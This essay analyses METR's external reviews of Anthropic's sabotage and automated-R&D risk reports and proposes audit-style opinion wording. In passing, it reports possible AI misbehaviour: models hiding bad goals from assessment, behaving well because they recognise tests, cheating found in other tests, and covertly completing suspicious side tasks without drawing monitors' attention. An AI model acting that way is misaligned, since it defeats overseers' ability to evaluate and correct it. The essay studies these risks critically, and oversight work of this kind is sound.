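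For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, and sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, interviewed key staff, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. METR could not publish the answers to the checklist.

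METR's main objection was to Anthropic's argument that a model plotting something complicated would reveal this in the reasoning it writes out before acting. METR replied that a model might not need to write down a simple bad motive, especially if training had put pressure on what it wrote. Opus 4 could then act badly by something like instinct, and Anthropic's tests might not show it. METR thought this unlikely given what it knew of earlier models and of Opus 4's limited abilities, so the objection only slightly reduced its confidence.

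Some of METR's smaller objections were about whether the evidence was relevant. Anthropic had cited how easily outsiders could trick Opus 4 as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR considered this very weak evidence, since a capable system can also be gullible.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Its published review lists three significant and nine minor issues, while an earlier draft listed six significant and 17 minor ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems after the earlier draft, which improved its risk report but also made its reasoning look better than it originally was. METR disclosed both counts, so readers can take this into account.

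In 2026 METR went further with Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and published separate reviews of the version it first received and Anthropic's revised version. METR recommends that readers use its review of the first version, dated February 11, though both reviews reach the same overall verdict.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the revised version of March 3, makes two main objections. First, Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in Anthropic's artificial test scenarios because it recognised them as tests, and other tests had found minor misbehaviour, such as cheating, that Anthropic's assessment had missed. Second, METR thought Anthropic had provided very little evidence of limits on what the model could do on its own. The main evidence was a small staff survey, which METR doubted would reliably catch worrying new abilities.

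Because of these doubts, METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment. It still agreed that the overall risk was very low. These judgments are consistent because, to do harm, a model that could hide bad goals would also need to have them and be able to act on them despite Anthropic's monitoring. METR accepted Anthropic's claims on both of those points. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

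METR dropped or softened several objections after private correspondence with Anthropic. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. METR at first considered it a significant issue that Anthropic said so little about the scan, but downgraded this to a minor issue after seeing more results. It also learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments, though Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of those.

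Anthropic also privately told METR about faults in an experiment that measured how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than reported, which slightly reassured METR about the model but also made it slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments. Similarly, when financial auditors find an error in a sample of invoices, correcting that invoice isn't enough, because the error suggests there are more in the invoices they didn't sample.

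### Sixteen answers

METR's next review, published in May 2026, focused on the staff survey. In February Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. It used AI research, the field it understands best, as an early indicator for the others. Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, so Anthropic considered the risk from automated research low for the time being.

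For the claim about AI research, Anthropic relied mainly on the survey, which had 16 respondents. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the questions, which Anthropic shared privately. The most important was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

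Fifteen people would all tick that box whether they each put the chance at 2% or at 45%. The results therefore couldn't show that the chance was small, however many people answered. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

Five of the 16 participants at first chose a different answer, as Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card. Anthropic sent them direct messages and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, thought less of the model's abilities. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But it told METR privately that one of the five had never answered the question directly and "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, whose summary it published alongside the updated one, METR treated this as a significant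 issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR dropped the issue from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. It graded this as minor because the summaries it saw gave no sign of strong pressure. But one-sided checking can distort a result even without pressure. Suppose four of 16 people are worried, 12 are not, and two in each group tick the wrong box. The first count shows four worried people, which happens to be right. If the company then questions only those four, the two who made a mistake change their answers and the count falls to two. Nobody questions the two worried people who ticked the reassuring box, so their mistakes remain. Anthropic could have avoided this by questioning all 16, or a random selection.

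The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. In the survey, Anthropic told staff that their answers were one of its main inputs for ruling a higher safety level in or out, and it put the crucial question under a label about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this a minor problem and calibration a more serious one. Its own randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI changes their work, especially with models they had hardly used.

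METR also treated the number of respondents as a minor issue and recommended a larger sample. A larger sample might help less than it seems, because colleagues' errors are probably correlated. The formula for the effective number of independent opinions gives

16 / (1 + 15 × 0.3) = 2.9

if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, and 1.9 if it is 0.5. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation. But at 0.3, doubling the survey to 32 employees would raise the number only from 2.9 to 3.1. Anthropic would probably learn more by adding a few people from outside the company who had spent as long with the model.

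The other two significant issues concerned the argument built on the survey. First, Anthropic had given no explicit reason why AI would automate AI research before, say, dangerous biology. METR thought AI research probably would come first, but hadn't investigated this deeply because it lacked expertise in biology and other fields. Second, a model might speed up AI research dramatically without completely replacing anybody. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress could still be fast enough to cause the dangers Anthropic had described.

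### Agreeing with a conclusion the evidence does not support

METR said that if it had to rely on the original report alone, it would probably disagree that the risk was very low. Anthropic's private material, which included examples of the model's mistakes, helped but was not enough. METR agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because people had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field.

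The updated review grades the main steps of Anthropic's argument as follows:

| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

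METR accepted Anthropic's starting point and its conclusion, but not the reasoning that connected them. In effect, METR carried out a reasonableness review, which the report failed, and then formed its own view of the risk, which is closer to de novo review. That view was favourable. A WTO panel or a court would have stopped after the reasonableness review, since a judge may not supply a good reason that an agency left out. METR had reason to continue because its readers also want to know whether the model is dangerous.

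The outside evidence also has limits. A lack of reports is reassuring only if someone would have reported the automation. A university laboratory probably would, but a company with a valuable new method or a state with a weapons programme would have good reason not to. Most of the months of public use came after Anthropic had released the model, so although they help show that the risk was in fact very low, Anthropic could not have relied on them when it decided to release. An auditor working before the release would have had the same survey but no such record, and would have had to withhold agreement.

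METR's grades don't capture this distinction well, because they measure how much an issue affects METR's view of the conclusion. METR wrote that without the outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more, and would have called some issues critical if the answers fell short. So a flaw that undermines the developer's argument gets a milder grade if the auditor knows something reassuring that the developer didn't write down. METR gave Anthropic's main conclusion the same grade for rigour in its March and May reviews, although it found the report's evidence inadequate only in May.

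Giving each issue two grades would solve this, one for its effect on the developer's argument and one for its effect on the auditor's view of the risk. The missing option below 50% might then be graded critical to the argument but only significant to METR's view of the risk.

### "Not yet" twice as fast

METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 report twice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published one of these reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on October 20. The review, which they call relatively lightweight, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* apparently refers to it, and summarizes it as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low. Reviewers who see only the report can find a gap in its reasoning, but they are unlikely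 to discover that a safeguard it describes was switched off.

The second review covered automated research and appeared on November 5. METR had far more information this time because it wrote the review during its 11-week study inside Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but calls it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

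Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. METR's two findings are compatible because a company sets an early-warning threshold below the level of danger, to leave itself time to prepare. The finding about the threshold matters even if the risk is low, because it determines whether these preparations are due.

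Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe the speed had doubled. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Opus 5.5, that a later system card estimated about 1.7, and that METR's data on unreleased models then raised the estimate to about 1.9. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. That is close to the wording of the threshold, though benchmark scores are only one sign of progress and AI probably caused only part of the increase.

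"Not yet 2" can be an honest best guess but a poor answer to the question an early warning is meant to settle. Suppose Anthropic's best guess in July was 1.7, with proportionally the same uncertainty as METR's range of 1.3 to 3 around an estimate of 2. If that range has an 80% chance of containing the truth, and the errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there was about a 30% chance that the true figure in July was already above 2. Anthropic could then say that it didn't believe it had reached the threshold, and METR could say that Anthropic plausibly had, without contradicting each other.

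The answer also depends on what the speed is compared with. If the rate before October 2025 was 1, the current rate is 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR estimates, the rate without the extra help from AI would be 1.2, so that help multiplies Anthropic's speed by

2 / 1.2 = 1.7.

But AI was already helping before October 2025. If it made research 1.2 times as fast then (an invented figure), the total speedup now is 1.2 × 1.7, or about 2. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold could choose the more convenient comparison, so an auditor should check that it used the one in its policy.

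Anthropic could object that if every plausible crossing counts, the real threshold is lower than the written one, and costly safeguards would arrive too early. The objection is fair if the auditor says "plausible" without giving a number. The developer can avoid both problems by saying in advance how sure it must be that a threshold has been crossed. For example, it could say it will treat the threshold as crossed once it sees at least a 25% chance that AI has doubled the speed of its research. The auditor could then compare its own estimate with 25%. For a threshold that serves as an early warning, the required chance should be well below 50%, because a company that waits until it is fairly sure has lost much of the time the warning was meant to provide.

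METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not describe herself as part of the study team, went further than the official verdict. Mowshowitz quotes her as writing in November that, judging by METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold "has already been crossed". Both statements may be right, since she was describing the situation as of November and METR's review concerned the models of July 15.

Sam McCandlish, responding for Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In the statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he did not discuss whether the July models had crossed the threshold. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed, its position under its policy, and new safety and security measures.

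Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company's cooperation. METR's record is not enough to settle this, because an auditor that agrees five times out of five may be lenient or may have reviewed five true claims. METR's criticisms in May and November are evidence that it does not approve whatever Anthropic writes. But neither criticism required METR to call a model dangerous when Anthropic had called it safe, which would be a much harder test of its independence.

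Readers also see only the reviews that METR publishes, and Anthropic could have vetoed at least the May and October reviews. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout its work on the May review that it was preparing one, so outsiders could have noticed if the review had never appeared.

### Four opinions from financial auditing

METR's reviews run to many pages, and a busy reader may remember only that METR agreed. Financial auditors deal with this problem by using four standard forms of opinion. An unqualified opinion means the accounts are sound in every respect that matters. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except for a particular item that is wrong or that the auditor couldn't check. An adverse opinion means the errors are large and pervasive enough to make the accounts as a whole unreliable. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion because it couldn't get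 enough evidence and the missing evidence could affect the accounts as a whole.

An AI auditor can decide whether a problem is pervasive by setting aside the affected evidence and asking whether the rest still supports the conclusion. For the developer's claim that there is a low risk of an amateur making a dangerous virus with the model's help, the four opinions might read as follows:

| Opinion | Model wording |
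|---|---|
| Unqualified | "The developer's evidence and reasoning support its conclusion that the risk is low. We tested the filter ourselves. We did not make our own estimate of what an amateur could do, but we checked the virologists' competence, the material they read and the reasons they gave." |
| Qualified | "The developer's evidence and reasoning support its conclusion that the risk is low, except for access through the contractors' platform, where we could not confirm that the filter was running." |
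| Adverse | "The developer's evidence does not support its conclusion that the risk is low. The conclusion depends on a survey whose most reassuring answer was 'less than 50%'. We have not found that the risk is high." |
| Disclaimer | "The developer's conclusion depends on the virologists' estimate, and we could not obtain the conversations on which they based it. We therefore give no opinion on whether the risk is low." |

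The qualified wording is right only if few people use the contractors' platform and the developer has other protections there. If tens of thousands of people could reach the unfiltered model through it, the exception would be too large for a qualified conclusion, and the auditor should give a disclaimer instead.

METR's October 2025 verdict comes closest to an unqualified opinion, accompanied by a list of weaknesses. Its March 2026 verdict resembles a qualified opinion, because METR accepted the conclusion but not the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide bad goals. The November verdict also resembles a qualified opinion, with Anthropic's statement about the threshold as the exception. The lightweight review of October 2026 is more like the report that accountants often give after limited work on a set of accounts. They state only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the accounts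 are wrong, which is a weaker statement than an audit opinion.

The May review fits none of the four. METR's judgement of the report was adverse, since the survey supported nearly everything else, but it agreed with the conclusion. A financial auditor gives an opinion on the accounts and leaves readers to judge the company's health for themselves. Readers of an AI audit can't do that as easily, so the auditor should add a separate sentence on the risk itself. For the May review, this might be:

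"The evidence in Anthropic's report does not establish that the risk is very low. On other evidence, most of which became available after the model's release, we believe that it is."

If the auditor has no evidence of its own, the second sentence should say that it has no view. It is safest to put the two judgements side by side, as METR did in its summary, because a developer will want to quote only the favourable one.

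METR has never given a disclaimer on a whole report. It came closest with Anthropic's assumption that AI research gives early warning about other fields, which METR called likely but did not investigate deeply. Readers could easily overlook that limit because METR agreed with a conclusion that covers every field. In a qualified opinion, METR would have stated the limit in the same sentence as its agreement: "except that we have not examined whether other fields might be automated first."

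### What companies do with the findings

A well-worded opinion improves safety only if the developer acts on it. In November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues published the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study of what companies do with outside evaluations. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. From 1,120 findings, they selected 211 that identified a particular model or developer and described a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

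Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. To count, a response had to be a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company had to attribute it explicitly to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

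Companies may have fixed some of the 86% without saying so. A developer that does this counts as not having responded, and there can be good reasons to keep quiet about security flaws. But even if companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the other 77 would still make up 43% of the significant findings. Outsiders also can't tell which findings were fixed, which is a problem for anyone deciding whether to trust the next model.

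A company can be more open, as Anthropic was with its pilot report. Anthropic published METR's review alongside the report and said that working with its reviewers had led it to revise its threat models and had supported training changes intended to make its models' reasoning easier to monitor.

Casper and his colleagues compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes. An auditor can do part of this without a new law. It can open each review by listing its recommendations from the previous one and stating which the developer has carried out, which the developer has refused, and which the auditor couldn't check. In March, and at greater length in May, METR criticised Anthropic's reliance on a small staff survey. If METR's next review had included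 such a list, readers would have known whether Anthropic still relied on one of these surveys in August.
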